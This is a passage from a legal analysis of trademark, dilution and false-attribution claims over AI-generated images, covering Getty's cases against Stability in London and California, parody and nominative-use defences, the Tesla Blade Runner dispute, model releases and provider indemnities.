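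Trademark law would also limit the new right. Artists would have to show that the false credit was likely to confuse people, so they could not stop others from working in their style. Geddes wants to preserve that freedom, so she also opposes letting artists claim their styles as trade dress.

Her account of the existing law is probably too pessimistic. She argues that, after *Dastar*, a publisher could name John Grisham as the author of a novel he did not write, as long as it correctly identified the maker of the physical book. But after the July 2025 draft of her article, the judges in the Cohere and Getty cases held that *Dastar* does not bar ordinary passing-off claims. If appeals courts agree, artists will have much of the protection she wants against false signatures without any action by Congress.

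State law may also help more than Geddes suggests. One of her main examples is Kim Jung Gi, a South Korean illustrator who died in October 2022. Three days later, a developer released a model trained on his drawings. Geddes thinks nobody could stop the developer from selling the model's output as Gi's undiscovered work, but a California statute protects the commercial value of a person's name and signature for 70 years after death, and it might cover sales in that state.

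The proposed definition also needs revision, because Geddes cites wording by another scholar, Justin Hughes, that would apply only to works "protected by copyright". A picture made from a short prompt probably has no copyright under American law. If a court applied this limit to the falsely signed picture, the amendment would not cover many of the forgeries that worry Geddes. Congress could avoid this by referring to the author of any expressive work, whether or not copyright protects it.

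Geddes acknowledges several objections. Unknown artists would gain little, because buyers would not recognise their names, and non-commercial posts like Price's would remain outside the law. An artist could also license her name for use on generated pictures, which would mislead buyers just as much as a forgery. Developers might argue that a duty to disclose where their pictures come from violates their right to free speech, although American courts generally allow reasonable disclosure rules that prevent deception.

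She also worries that large rights holders would use the new claim to frighten people who merely imitate a style. She would limit the remedy to correct labelling, without statutory damages or the defendant's profits, and make claimants prove that the false credit was likely to influence buyers. Courts could also order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. These limits would discourage weak claims by large companies, but they might also discourage Bell, who would risk having to pay a developer's legal bill to get a label corrected.

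In Hanuka's and Friedman's cases, somebody was selling work under someone else's name. The sellers may have been hard to find, but it was clear what they had done wrong. Nobody chose to sell work under Bell's signature, and a new definition of "origin" would not settle whether the developer or Price had used her name.

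## Dilution and damage to a mark's reputation

A well-known mark can lose value even if nobody is confused about where goods come from. If a company sold Rolex toilet paper, few shoppers would think the watchmaker had made it, but the name might gradually stop suggesting expensive watches. Getty brought claims for this kind of damage in the UK and the US. The claims failed at trial in London. In California, Getty has so far only had to persuade a judge that they are plausible.

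### The three injuries in UK law

Section 10(3) of the Trade Marks Act 1994 protects registered marks that have a reputation in the UK. The sign must be identical or similar to the mark, but the goods can be completely different. The owner must show that the sign brings the mark to the average consumer's mind, which lawyers call a link, and that this causes at least one of three injuries:

- **Weakened distinctiveness:** the mark becomes less able to make people think immediately of its owner's goods.
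- **Damaged reputation, or tarnishment:** the mark becomes less attractive because people associate it with something unpleasant or of poor quality.
- **Unfair advantage, or free-riding:** the defendant benefits from the mark's reputation, whether or not the mark suffers.

British lawyers often use "dilution" for the first injury alone, whereas American law uses it for the first two.

Stability admitted that Getty's marks had a reputation and did not contest that consumers would link the signs to those marks. Once the High Court had decided that Stability was using the signs in trade, the only remaining question under section 10(3) was whether that use had caused an injury.

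To prove injury, the owner must show a change in the economic behaviour of the average consumer of its own goods, or a serious likelihood of one. In Getty's case, that consumer is someone who licenses stock pictures. The CJEU set this requirement for weakened distinctiveness in *Intel v CPM*. In a 2025 dispute between the cider maker Thatchers and the supermarket Aldi, the Court of Appeal described it as a general requirement of section 10(3).

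The owner can prove a change in buying habits without a witness who has stopped buying. A court can infer the change from the probabilities and from normal practice in the trade, but not from mere supposition. For example, evidence that advertising agencies avoid suppliers whose names appear on pornography might support an inference even if Getty could not identify a lost customer.

### Weakened distinctiveness

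In its statement of case, Getty alleged a change in customers' behaviour only for this injury. It claimed that customers would use Stable Diffusion to make pictures like Getty's without paying a licence fee. The judge called this unsustainable. Because this was a trademark claim, the generated picture would need to have a watermark on it, so a customer trying to avoid the fee would end up with another unusable picture.

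The allegation also attributes the lost sales to the wrong cause. A designer who stops buying stock photographs because Stable Diffusion makes good, clean pictures has changed their economic behaviour at Getty's expense, but would have done so even if the model had never drawn a watermark. Section 10(3) covers harm caused by the sign, so it does not cover ordinary competition from generated pictures.

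The judge was reluctant to reject the claim just because of how Getty had drafted it, so she also considered an argument from Getty's closing submissions. Getty said that a "proliferation" of generated pictures with its marks would inevitably weaken the marks. She accepted that the marks were highly distinctive and that a clear watermark would bring them strongly to mind. She said these points might have done much to prove the injury in a more conventional case.

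Getty struggled to prove the scale of the problem. The judge had found only three signs similar enough to the marks, and she had no evidence of a watermark from ordinary use after early 2023. She could not extrapolate from the examples because every generated watermark is different. Even a reliable count of all the Stable Diffusion watermarks seen in the UK would not have shown how many were clear enough to weaken the marks, whereas if a brewer copies a rival's label, a court can examine one bottle and then count the sales.

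One infringing sign was enough for Getty's claims based on confusion, but a mark usually loses distinctiveness through repeated use of similar signs, so a few examples are much weaker evidence of that loss. The judge's conclusion seems right on the evidence she had. Oddly, though, it may make a developer whose model draws thousands of different watermarks harder to sue than a trader who copies one label thousands of times.

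### Offensive pictures

At trial, Getty concentrated on damage to its reputation. Its most serious allegation was that Stable Diffusion could put Getty's name on pornography. The model could generate both pornographic images and Getty watermarks, so Getty argued that the two would probably sometimes appear together.

There was good evidence that the model could produce pornography. The technical experts agreed that LAION-5B contained sexual and violent pictures, and that models trained on them could produce similar ones. Stability's developers filtered the training pictures for version 2, but one of the company's witnesses accepted that even later models occasionally produced pornographic images. In internal messages from April 2024, an employee worried that colleagues had obtained such material from DreamStudio "in like two seconds".

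Getty's evidence of the combination came from its own legal team. When the team asked for "news photo" pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus at an awards ceremony, some results showed her partly undressed, with a Getty watermark, although the prompts had not asked for nudity. Stability pointed out that the team had generated at least 1,000 pictures of Cyrus and only 19 had watermarks.

The judge accepted that an ordinary user of version 2.1 could have had the same experience, but there was no evidence that anyone had. She thought a user might discard a watermarked image of a temple garden without complaining, but she would have expected many complaints if children had asked for images of a favourite pop star and received pornography. She also did not know whether Cyrus was a typical example, because Getty's own websites contained revealing photographs of the singer, which might explain the results.

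The judge agreed with Stability that users who deliberately sought out pornography would see a watermark as a by-product of their own efforts, and would not think that Getty approved of the picture. Getty's experiments had produced no violent pictures or propaganda, and there was no evidence of any offensive picture with an iStock watermark.

She rejected this claim on the evidence and did not rule out the legal theory. If people in the UK had obtained pornographic pictures with Getty watermarks by accident, she said, that would have been "good and persuasive evidence of tarnishment". Her point about the lack of complaints is stronger for DreamStudio, where users had a company to complain to, than for downloaded models. Someone who runs a model at home might delete the picture without telling anyone.

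### Poor pictures and fake photographs

Getty also argued that distorted pictures harmed its reputation for quality, and that AI-generated pictures would undermine its watermark as a guarantee that a photograph was genuine. The second argument matters most for news, because newspapers use Getty partly for its assurance that its news photographs are unaltered. That assurance is worth less if fake photographs circulate with Getty's name on them. However, the judge found no evidence that anyone had used Stable Diffusion's pictures to spread false information.

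She accepted that, in principle, poor pictures could harm Getty's reputation. A picture would have to be bad enough to reflect poorly on Getty, but convincing enough for viewers to connect it with the company. Two pictures that the legal team had made, one with the prompt "Obama, news photo", were bad enough but not convincing enough, because each had two extremely distorted watermarks. Other pictures might have met both conditions, but she could not tell how often this had happened, and again there was no evidence that customers had changed their behaviour.

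As image generators improve, false Getty watermarks on their output will do less harm to Getty's reputation for quality, but they could seriously harm its reputation for authenticity if they appear on convincing fakes of news events.

### Unfair advantage

Getty alleged that Stability had taken advantage of Getty's investment in the marks, either deliberately or in effect. English courts are more likely to find an advantage unfair if the defendant intended it, but they do not always require intent. The judge rejected both versions of the claim. From version 2 onwards, Stability had tried to filter out watermarks, and she found it hard to see how Getty's reputation could benefit Stability through pictures that people were likely to discard.

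She did not discuss one counterargument. She had found that many users would think Getty had licensed its photographs to Stability, and that belief could make Stability's service seem more respectable. But the one user known to have raised the question with Getty, in October 2022, wanted to know whether the pictures were legal to use, so a watermark may put off as many customers as it attracts. The counterargument would be more convincing for a mark that improves the picture, such as a famous illustrator's signature on a caricature or a sportswear logo that makes a generated shoe look real.

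### Household names in the United States

Section 43(c) of the Lanham Act creates the federal dilution claim, which covers blurring (roughly, weakened distinctiveness) and tarnishment. The owner must prove that its mark is distinctive and famous, that the defendant began using the mark in commerce after it became famous, and that this use is likely to cause blurring or tarnishment. The owner does not have to prove confusion, competition between the two businesses or actual economic injury.

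In 2003 the Supreme Court held that the lingerie company Victoria's Secret had to prove that a shop called Victor's Little Secret had actually diluted its mark. In 2006 Congress made dilution easier to prove by requiring only that it be likely, but it also restricted the claim to marks that the general consuming public of the United States widely recognises. Fame within one trade or region, known as niche fame, is no longer enough.

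In its motion to dismiss, Stability AI cited a decision that gave Budweiser beer, Camel cigarettes and Barbie dolls as examples of household names famous enough for a dilution claim. The company also listed marks that had failed this test, including Pinterest, which had 25 million monthly US users, and the University of Texas's longhorn logo.

### Getty's claim in California

Getty Images' *Complaint* (2025) alleged that Stability had diluted its marks by putting them on low-quality and sometimes "bizarre or grotesque" pictures, and that the model's ability to produce pornography created a risk of further harm. It also cited a December 2024 investigation in which the website Photutorial found it "very easy" to get Getty's watermark from Stable Diffusion. The investigation is more recent than the examples of ordinary use in the English trial, but the investigators were looking for watermarks,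 so their results do not show how often ordinary users saw them.

Stability mainly responded that Getty was not famous enough. It argued that Getty's 708,000 customers were a tiny fraction of the population and mostly professionals in a specialised market, and that the appearance of Getty's photographs in newspapers did not show that the public knew Getty's name. Getty Images (2025) replied that those newspapers reached readers of all kinds, and that Pinterest's claim had survived the pleading stage and failed only after a trial.

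In April 2026 Judge Thompson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Getty's federal dilution claim and a similar California claim continue. She considered four statutory factors. Getty's 2.8 billion annual searches, more than 708,000 customers and daily appearances in major publications supported the first two, publicity and sales. Its eight federal registrations satisfied the last. She noted that Getty had alleged nothing specific about the remaining factor, actual recognition of the mark, but thought it plausible from all the alleged facts that the general public recognised the name.

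LexBlog also notes this gap, which could be serious at trial. The number of searches does not show how many people know the name. If Getty's customers made all 2.8 billion searches, they would average nearly 4,000 each per year. Many searches probably come from people who never buy anything, but heavy use by professionals could still account for most of the total. The customers and searches are also worldwide, while the federal test concerns the American public. A survey of ordinary American consumers would be much better evidence.

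### Newspapers' names on generated text

Publishers have made claims about text that are similar to Getty's complaint about poor pictures. In April 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, let several newspapers, including the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Denver Post*, continue with dilution claims against OpenAI. According to The Global Legal Post's *US judge refuses OpenAI's motion to dismiss New York Times copyright infringement*, the newspapers alleged that OpenAI had attached their names to "lower quality and inaccurate writing". As in California, the parties disputed whether the marks were famous, and the judge decided only whether the newspapers had alleged enough.

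Whether a dilution claim survives a motion to dismiss can depend on the wording of the complaint. In a later decision in the same litigation, the publisher Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI had diluted seven of its marks. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, allowed the claim only for Mashable. Ziff Davis had alleged that the website operated and had become well known under the Mashable mark, but for the other six marks it described popular brands without connecting their popularity to the marks. At least one of those brands had 23.9 million visitors a month, compared with Mashable's 12.9 million. Surviving a motion to dismiss is therefore weak evidence that a mark is a household name.

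These claims will probably not show how a court would assess dilution by generated text. The plaintiffs had voluntarily dropped their dilution claim by August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

### Why Getty lost in London but not in California

The two courts focused on different parts of the claim. In London, Stability conceded that Getty's marks had a reputation, but Getty lost because it could not prove injury. In California, Stability disputed that the marks were famous and barely challenged the allegation of injury, so Judge Thompson did not analyse blurring or tarnishment.

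American law is more favourable to Getty on injury because it does not require a change in customers' economic behaviour. Getty can also rely on pictures that users received anywhere in the United States, whereas the English court needed evidence about users in the UK.

The stage of the case probably mattered more than these legal differences. Judge Thompson had only Getty's allegations, while the English judge had heard witnesses and could ask whether anyone had received a pornographic picture with a Getty watermark. If the Californian case goes to trial, Getty will need evidence that the public knows its name and that the watermarks are likely to harm it. The experiments that failed to persuade the English judge could be criticised again for showing what the model can do rather than what users saw.

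### Who cannot use these claims

Most individual artists cannot sue for dilution in the United States, because hardly any are household names. Jason Seiler may be well known among people who follow caricature, but niche fame is not enough. A court dismissed a similar claim under California law from a performer known mainly to fans of regional Mexican music. The estate of an artist as famous as Picasso might qualify, but a working illustrator almost certainly would not, and neither would most small photo agencies and design studios.

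Section 10(3) sets a lower threshold in the UK, where a mark can have a reputation if a significant part of the relevant buyers know it. An illustrator who is well known to magazine editors might meet that test. However, the section protects only registered marks, which most illustrators lack.

An illustrator who had registered her name would still have to prove an injury, but she might find this easier than Getty did. If a magazine cancelled Nora Bell's commission after its editor saw an obscene generated picture with her signature, that would be direct evidence that a customer's economic behaviour had changed. For someone with only a few regular clients, one cancellation could be a serious loss.

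## Marks that users ask for, and businesses that publish the image

A user who asks for a mark by name has usually chosen it for a reason, and some of those reasons are lawful. Suppose a small greeting-card company types four prompts into a hosted generator and gets the mark it asked for each time:

1. "A rainy high street with a Greggs bakery on the corner"
2. "The Starbucks mermaid asleep over her fifth espresso"
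3. "A Rolex advertisement recommending our Father's Day cards"
4. "A caricature of a dentist, signed by Nora Bell"

The company puts the Rolex picture on its website and sells the other three as cards. Both uses are commercial, so the company lacks Tom Price's defense that he was only wishing his boss a happy birthday. It also can't blame the generator for choosing the mark. The law is unsettled on whether the developer also uses a mark that a user requests. If the mark's owner accused the developer only of helping the card company infringe, the owner would first have to prove that the company infringed. The company's own liability depends on how buyers would understand each picture.

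### A shop sign in a street scene

The bakery card is the safest of the four. A Greggs sign over a Greggs shop is only part of the scene, like the football badge the court allowed on the confectionery company's cards in *Trebor Bassett*.

The CJEU took a similar approach in *Adam Opel v Autec* (2007). Autec sold a remote-controlled model of an Opel Astra with Opel's badge on the grille. Opel had registered the badge for toys as well as cars, so the sign and the goods were both identical to those in the registration. The CJEU held that Opel could object on that basis only if the badge on the toy affected the functions of its mark. The badge did not mislead toy buyers about the toy's origin if they saw it as a detail of an accurate model and did not think that Opel had made or licensed the toy.

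The defence weakens as the mark becomes a larger part of the picture. Matthew Reed sold Arsenal scarves outside the football club's ground, with a notice on his stall saying they were unofficial. In 2002 the CJEU held that Arsenal could still object, because people who saw the scarves away from the stall might think they came from the club. A card that showed only the Greggs logo would be closer to Reed's scarves than to the confectionery company's cards.

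American courts have considered the same problem with paintings. The University of Alabama sued Daniel Moore, whose paintings of famous moments from its football games showed the team's uniforms. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, allowed Moore to sell the paintings as prints and calendars. It sent the dispute over mugs and similar products back to the lower court.

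A generator can undermine a good defence by adding the mark in places the user didn't ask for. If the bakery's name also appears on a passing bus and in the bottom corner of the card, the name in the corner looks like a publisher's credit, even though the shop sign is still part of the street scene.

### Naming a brand in order to refer to it

Cohere tried to rely on a defence called nominative use. The leading American case on that defence began when two newspapers ran telephone polls on readers' favourite member of the band New Kids on the Block. The band sued because the newspapers charged for the calls. In 1992 the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled for the newspapers and set three conditions. The band had to be hard to identify without its name, the newspapers could use no more of the mark than they needed, and they could do nothing to suggest the band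 had sponsored the polls.

The Trade Marks Act 1994 has a comparable defence for people who use a mark to identify or refer to the owner's goods or services, as long as they follow honest practices in their trade. The card company could therefore list its picture as "High street with Greggs". It could not use the defence for the Rolex picture, which suggests sponsorship. The American test forbids that suggestion, and few people would call it honest.

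The defence does not cover the dentist's caricature either, because Bell's signature refers to a drawing by Bell and no such drawing exists. A caption such as "inspired by Nora Bell's caricatures" would refer to something real, but it might still mislead people if the company printed it so prominently that she seemed to have approved the card.

### Parody after *Jack Daniel's*

The sleeping mermaid is a joke about coffee, and American law gives jokes some extra protection. The rule comes from *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), in which the dancer Ginger Rogers sued over *Ginger and Fred*, Federico Fellini's film about two Italian cabaret performers who used to imitate Rogers and Fred Astaire. The federal appeals court in New York allowed the title because it was relevant to the story and did not explicitly mislead anyone about who had made the film. A survey suggested that some people thought Rogers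 was involved, but the court considered the risk of confusion too small to outweigh the interest in free expression.

Courts later extended the rule from titles to the contents of films, games and pictures. Some also extended it to ordinary products, until the Supreme Court stopped them in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023). VIP sold a dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle, labelled "Bad Spaniels" and with jokes about dog mess. The Court held that *Rogers* does not apply when a defendant uses a mark to identify the source of its own goods, even if the mark is also a joke. The owner must then prove likely confusion in the usual way, and the humour matters only because an obvious parody is less likely to confuse people. When the case returned to the trial court, VIP won on confusion but lost on dilution, because the judge found that the toy tarnished the whiskey's reputation.

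The card company therefore has a better chance if the mermaid is only the subject of the card and the company's own name is on the back. If it used the sleeping mermaid as the logo for a range of cards, it would be in VIP's position. It would also lose the parody exception in American dilution law, because the exception does not cover marks that identify the defendant's own goods.

It must also add something of its own. In *Gordon v. Drape Creative* (2018), the maker of a popular video about a honey badger, who sold greeting cards with his catchphrase "Honey Badger Don't Care", sued a company that had printed the phrase in its own cards with small variations. The appeals court for the western states held that a jury could find the company's cards explicitly misleading, since the defendants had used the phrase much as he did and might have added little artistic expression. An image of an exhausted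 mermaid adds more new expression than a card that repeats someone else's catchphrase.

UK trademark law has no equivalent of *Rogers*, and the UK's copyright exception for parody does not extend to trademarks. The company would argue that nobody could take the card for a Starbucks product. If Starbucks relied on its reputation instead, the company would have to argue that the card did no harm or that the company had "due cause" to use the mark. Section 10(3) contains the "due cause" exception, but how it applies to jokes is uncertain.

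### Fake advertisements and requested signatures

A fake advertisement can also be satire, but it is riskier because it looks like a real one. In 1989 the humour magazine *Snicker* put a mock advertisement for "Michelob Oily" on its back cover, after an oil spill in a river that supplied water to the brewer, Anheuser-Busch. In a survey commissioned by the brewer, only 6% of people thought the advertisement was real, but 58% thought the magazine needed permission to use the brewer's marks. In 1994 a federal appeals court ruled for the brewer, partly because the magazine had copied the marks almost exactly and printed its disclaimer in tiny type.

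The 58% figure is weak evidence of confusion, because people may believe a publisher needs permission without believing it got it. The decision still shows why a generator's accuracy can harm the user. A model that has learned the real logo may reproduce it exactly, whereas a cartoonist drawing a spoof by hand tends to exaggerate it.

The card company's picture uses Rolex's name to sell cards and is not a spoof, so *Rogers* would be of little use. A visitor to the website could reasonably think that Rolex had agreed to a promotion, and a small disclaimer that the picture is a joke would probably not help much.

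The company's excuse is weakest for the signed caricature, because people read a signature as naming the artist. That makes it a designation of source of the kind the Supreme Court described in *Jack Daniel's*. In a memo republished by Conventus Law, the law firm Skadden applied that decision to AI works marketed under real artists' names. Its example was "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song with AI imitations of the singers Drake and The Weeknd. The song became popular because people could identify them, so Skadden thought the singers could argue that its distributors were trading on their goodwill. Skadden concluded that developers and distributors could no longer count on *Rogers* to end such a case early.

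Because the company asked for Bell's signature, she also avoids the difficulties she faced when it appeared by accident. The company typed her name, so it used the name knowingly, as California's publicity statute requires. It would also find it hard to deny that the signature refers to her. In the UK, selling the cards would also count as issuing copies of a falsely attributed work to the public.

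### Tesla's picture of *Blade Runner*

One court has applied *Rogers* to an AI-generated picture. On 10 October 2024, Tesla launched its planned driverless taxi, the Cybercab, at a Warner Bros. studio lot in California. Alcon Entertainment, the producer of *Blade Runner 2049*, had refused that day to let Tesla use a still from the film, partly because it did not want to be associated with Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Alcon alleges that Tesla and Musk used an AI image generator to make a substitute. The audience saw an image of a man in a long coat looking out over a ruined city in orange light for about 11 seconds. Musk told them, "I love 'Blade Runner,' but I don't know if we want that future."

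Alcon sued Tesla, Musk and Warner Bros. Discovery for false endorsement and copyright infringement, but did not sue the developer of the generator. The only name Alcon could cite was the one Musk spoke. The rest of its complaint was about the look of the picture, not a generated signature or watermark.

In April 2025, Judge George Wu of the US District Court for the Central District of California found several faults with the endorsement claim in *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc., et al* (2025). He doubted that people would be confused, because Tesla sells cars and Alcon makes films. He also held that *Rogers* still applied after *Jack Daniel's*, because Tesla had not used the words "Blade Runner" as a mark. The words were relevant to Musk's contrast between a bleak future and a hopeful one, and they did not explicitly mislead anybody. The judge also rejected Alcon's attempt to treat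 the film's imagery as trade dress, because he could not see how anyone would list the protected features of an hours-long film.

Judge Wu let Alcon file a new complaint, which ran to 96 pages. The US District Court for the Central District of California then rejected the endorsement claim for good, holding that "implications, inferences and evocations are not enough". Alcon had relied on the honey badger case, but Judge Wu thought that Musk was, if anything, distancing Tesla from the film. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla ‘Blade Runner 2049' Image Use Suit Shaved Again by Judge* (2025) reported that he adopted the ruling after a hearing on 11 September.

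His doubt about unrelated goods is the least persuasive part of the reasoning, because carmakers pay to appear in films. According to the National Law Review's *The Dangers of Using AI Generated Imagery In Audiovisual Works* (2024), Alcon alleged that it had received sums "in the eight figures" for associating car brands with this film. Viewers who know about such deals might well suspect one here, although Musk would be unlikely to announce a deal by saying "I don't know if we want that future."

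It is also debatable whether a product launch deserves the same protection as a film. Judge Wu called the launch an "expressive" promotional presentation and noted that Alcon had not explained how the Supreme Court's decisions on commercial speech affected the test. In *Andersen*, by contrast, Judge Orrick left open whether promoting an image generator was artistic. Tesla (2025) also argued that criticising the future depicted in the film was nominative fair use, but Judge Wu did not need that defence to dismiss the claim.

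The copyright claim has lasted longer. Judge Wu refused to dismiss it against Tesla and Musk, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). He found it plausible that someone had copied the film or a still from it while making the picture, and he left fair use for a later stage. Zazoom's *Blade Runner 2049* (2026) reported that by 8 November 2026 Alcon had settled with Warner Bros. Discovery on undisclosed terms, while the claim against Tesla and Musk continued. The two sides have argued over whether Musk must sit for a deposition, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

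A publisher whose picture only reminds people of a brand may be safe under the Lanham Act but still face years of copyright litigation. A legible name or signature on the picture strengthens the trademark claim, because the mark's owner no longer has to rely on what the picture evokes.

### Could *Rogers* protect an accidental watermark?

Courts treat pictures as expression, so the publisher of a generated image of a temple garden with Getty's name across it might argue that *Rogers* protects the whole image, including the watermark.

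The publisher would first have to avoid *Jack Daniel's* by showing that it was not using Getty's name to identify the source of its picture. It could truthfully say that the generator had added the name by accident, so nobody had used it to identify anything. But that would make it harder to satisfy *Rogers*, which requires the mark to have some artistic relevance to the picture. Although American courts require very little relevance, a watermark that nobody wanted has nothing to do with a temple garden.

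Even if a court found some relevance, the watermark might be explicitly misleading. In the honey badger case, the defendants' use of the phrase in the same way as its owner counted against them. A false Getty watermark appears across a picture the same way the real one does, and nothing else in the image explains it.

An artist could give the watermark a meaning later. Suppose a photographer exhibits 20 generated pictures with garbled Getty watermarks to comment on how developers trained their models. The photographer has a good claim to protection under *Rogers* because he or she has chosen to make the watermarks the subject of the work. That choice would not help the developer, which had no such purpose when it delivered the pictures.

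American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects words or pictures that a model produces without any human choosing them. In May 2025, in a case about the death of a teenager who had used a Character.AI chatbot, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. An unwanted watermark seems even less likely than a chatbot's reply to count as speech, because it doesn't respond to anything the user asked.

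### Publishers that do not notice the mark

Suppose the card company asks for a harbour at sunset, overlooks a faint iStock watermark in the waves, and prints and sells 5,000 cards. Infringement does not depend on intent, so the company can still be liable in both countries if enough buyers are likely to be misled.

Holding the company liable for a watermark it didn't notice is strict, but there are reasons for it. A buyer who sees the watermark is just as likely to be misled if the company missed it. The company also chose the picture, approved the proof and put the cards on sale, so it meets the English requirement of control more easily than the developer does. If failing to notice a watermark were a defence, publishers would have less reason to check their pictures closely.

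The result may be different if the company does not sell the picture itself. Suppose a baker uses the same harbour scene as the background of a poster for bread. The watermark suggests where the picture came from, but customers will not think that iStock made the bread. Both the UK and American statutes require a connection between the sign and goods or services, so iStock would have a weaker claim against the baker than against the card company. A sportswear logo on a poster for a gym would be riskier, because customers could easily think that the brand sponsored the gym.

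Intent still matters. Judges are more likely to find confusion if the defendant meant to cause it, since a trader who copies a mark to mislead customers presumably expects to succeed. A publisher that knows a mark is false also cannot claim that it followed honest practices. Deliberately using a counterfeit mark in trade can be a crime in both countries, but publishing an image with an overlooked watermark is not.

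The Lanham Act also partly protects some innocent infringers. A firm that only prints marks for others, or a newspaper or website that carries someone else's infringing paid advertisement, faces only a court order not to do it again if it infringed innocently. A print shop that produced the harbour cards could use this rule, but the card company could not, because it was selling its own product.

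The company is also no longer innocent once iStock writes to it with a photograph of the card, because with every later sale it is choosing to keep selling the card.

### The Rainbow photographs

Some publishers have permission, and the dispute is about what it covers. Francheska Pujols, a model in New York, sued the clothing retailer Rainbow on 22 May 2026, according to PetaPixel's *Model Sues Fashion Brand After it AI-Generated Pictures of Her* (2026). She had posed for Rainbow's photographs and signed a release in September 2024. She alleges that Rainbow then used AI to make new pictures of her, with poses, clothes and settings that were never part of the shoot. At least one showed underwear she had not modelled.

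Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* explains that her claims include false endorsement under the Lanham Act, because customers would supposedly think that she still endorsed Rainbow. She also relies on New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbids businesses to use a person's picture in advertising without written consent. That claim looks stronger because the New York statute protects people who are not famous, whereas false endorsement depends on customers recognising her, and many shoppers do not know the name of the model in a clothing advertisement.

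Rainbow asked the court to dismiss the case in July. The Fashion Law's *Rainbow Says Existing Model Releases Already Cover AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports that the company's argument is mostly about the contract. The release let Rainbow alter and combine the pictures "without restriction as to changes or transformations", and did not rule out any technology. Pujols replies, in effect, that permission to alter a photograph does not include permission to invent one. The case was still pending on 27 August, according to Day Pitney's *AI Replicas Put Fashion Brands at Risk* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

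The influencer Molly Tranchin filed a similar lawsuit against the lingerie company EBY on 9 June. The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to “Alter” Influencer Content?* reports that she accuses EBY of posting a partly nude AI-generated "deepfake" video of her in an advertising campaign.

Rainbow's case is useful mainly because Pujols sued the business that published the pictures, and that business defended itself with a contract. Like Alcon's case, it involves no generated signature or watermark. A publisher that finds a stranger's mark on its picture has no such contract with the mark's owner. Even a release as broad as Rainbow's binds only the model, so if the software had drawn another company's logo on her jacket, her consent would not have protected Rainbow from that company's claim.

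### What the providers promise to pay for

A publisher might hope that the company behind the generator will pay if an owner sues. Several providers offer business customers an indemnity, which is a promise to defend them against certain claims and cover the resulting losses. The promises are much better for copyright than for trademarks. As the standard terms stood in 2025:

| Provider | Trademark claims over generated pictures |
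|---|---|
| OpenAI (API and business services) | Excluded if the claim is about the customer's use of the output in trade or commerce |
| Google (covered Cloud services) | Excluded on the same basis |
| Microsoft (Customer Copyright Commitment) | Excluded on the same basis |
| Adobe (eligible Firefly business plans) | Covered, subject to conditions and exceptions |

The exclusions depended on the kind of claim, not on what the user had typed. The card company would therefore have had no cover for the Rolex advertisement, which was its own idea, or for the iStock watermark in the harbour image, which it had not asked for. But if a photographer claimed that the harbour image copied her picture, the indemnity could apply, as long as the company had left the provider's filters on and had no reason to think the image was infringing.

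Providers have an understandable reason for this. Whether a logo infringes depends largely on how the customer uses it, and a provider cannot tell whether a picture of a Rolex will illustrate a news story or sell fake watches. The reason is much less convincing when the customer did not ask for a watermark and the developer may have been able to prevent it.

Adobe's indemnity covered trademark claims, but only for certain Firefly features and customers, and not where the claim arose from something the customer had added. Adobe has marketed Firefly as trained on licensed and public-domain pictures, and such training makes the indemnity less expensive to offer.

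People on free or personal plans generally had no indemnity. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, businesses that used those services agreed to indemnify OpenAI. Providers revise their terms often, so a publisher needs to check whether the version in its own contract covers the model and plan it uses. None of these terms binds the owner of the mark, who can sue the card company even if someone else has agreed to pay the company's legal fees.

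## Proving infringement and what a court can order

A trademark owner who sues an AI developer may have no marked picture to show the judge, unlike an owner who sues a greeting-card company over a card. The user has probably deleted the picture and made another, and the same prompt will produce something different next time. Getty spent millions of pounds on its English case but could not trace one marked picture to an ordinary user in the UK.

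### The threshold question

Stability argued at the end of the trial that Getty had not proved that anyone in the UK had received a watermark in ordinary use. The High Court treated this as a threshold question and answered it separately for each version of Stable Diffusion, because the developers had used different training pictures and filters for each one. Getty had to show that each version had probably produced at least one "Getty Images" watermark and one "iStock" watermark for a user in the UK.

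One picture was enough because Stability had not pleaded that the watermarks were too rare to matter. Its lawyers had also conceded that version 1 produced them to a "non-trivial" extent worldwide. A developer in a later case would probably plead that such marks were rare, and the trademark owner might then have to prove how often the mark appears.

Getty had collected 26 pictures with "Getty Images" watermarks that other people had posted online or sent in, as well as some with "iStock" watermarks. Few came with useful details, and Getty could name the model version for only six. One of those six, a steampunk musician attributed to SDXL, dated from almost six weeks before SDXL's first public release. Some reports involved platforms unconnected with Stability, including one from a Reddit user who compared getting a clear watermark to "winning a lottery" and, apparently, one from a customer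 in Latin America who wrote to Getty in March 2023.

A complaint that a DreamStudio user sent to Stability itself in February 2023 was more useful. The user wrote that it was "not the first time" a picture had come back with Getty's watermark. Stability's support team replied that the training data had probably included watermarked pictures, and called the result "an unfortunate byproduct".

None of these users was known to be in the UK. The judge inferred that the same thing had happened there, since nobody had suggested that the models worked differently in different countries. That inference seems right, because a model's weights are the same wherever its users are.

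### Getty's experiments

Getty's solicitors, working with Hany Farid, tried to generate images with watermarks. They used captions from Getty's website as prompts, along with captions reworded by ChatGPT and prompts they wrote themselves. The table counts the watermarked images from these experiments that Getty relied on, so it does not show how often watermarks appeared.

| Version | Copied captions | Reworded captions | Other prompts | Had a UK user probably met a watermark? |
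|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | Yes, both marks |
| 1.3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Yes, both marks |
| 1.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | Yes, both marks |
| 2.0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | Getty Images only |
| 2.1 | 9 | 9 | 4 | Getty Images only |
| SDXL | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

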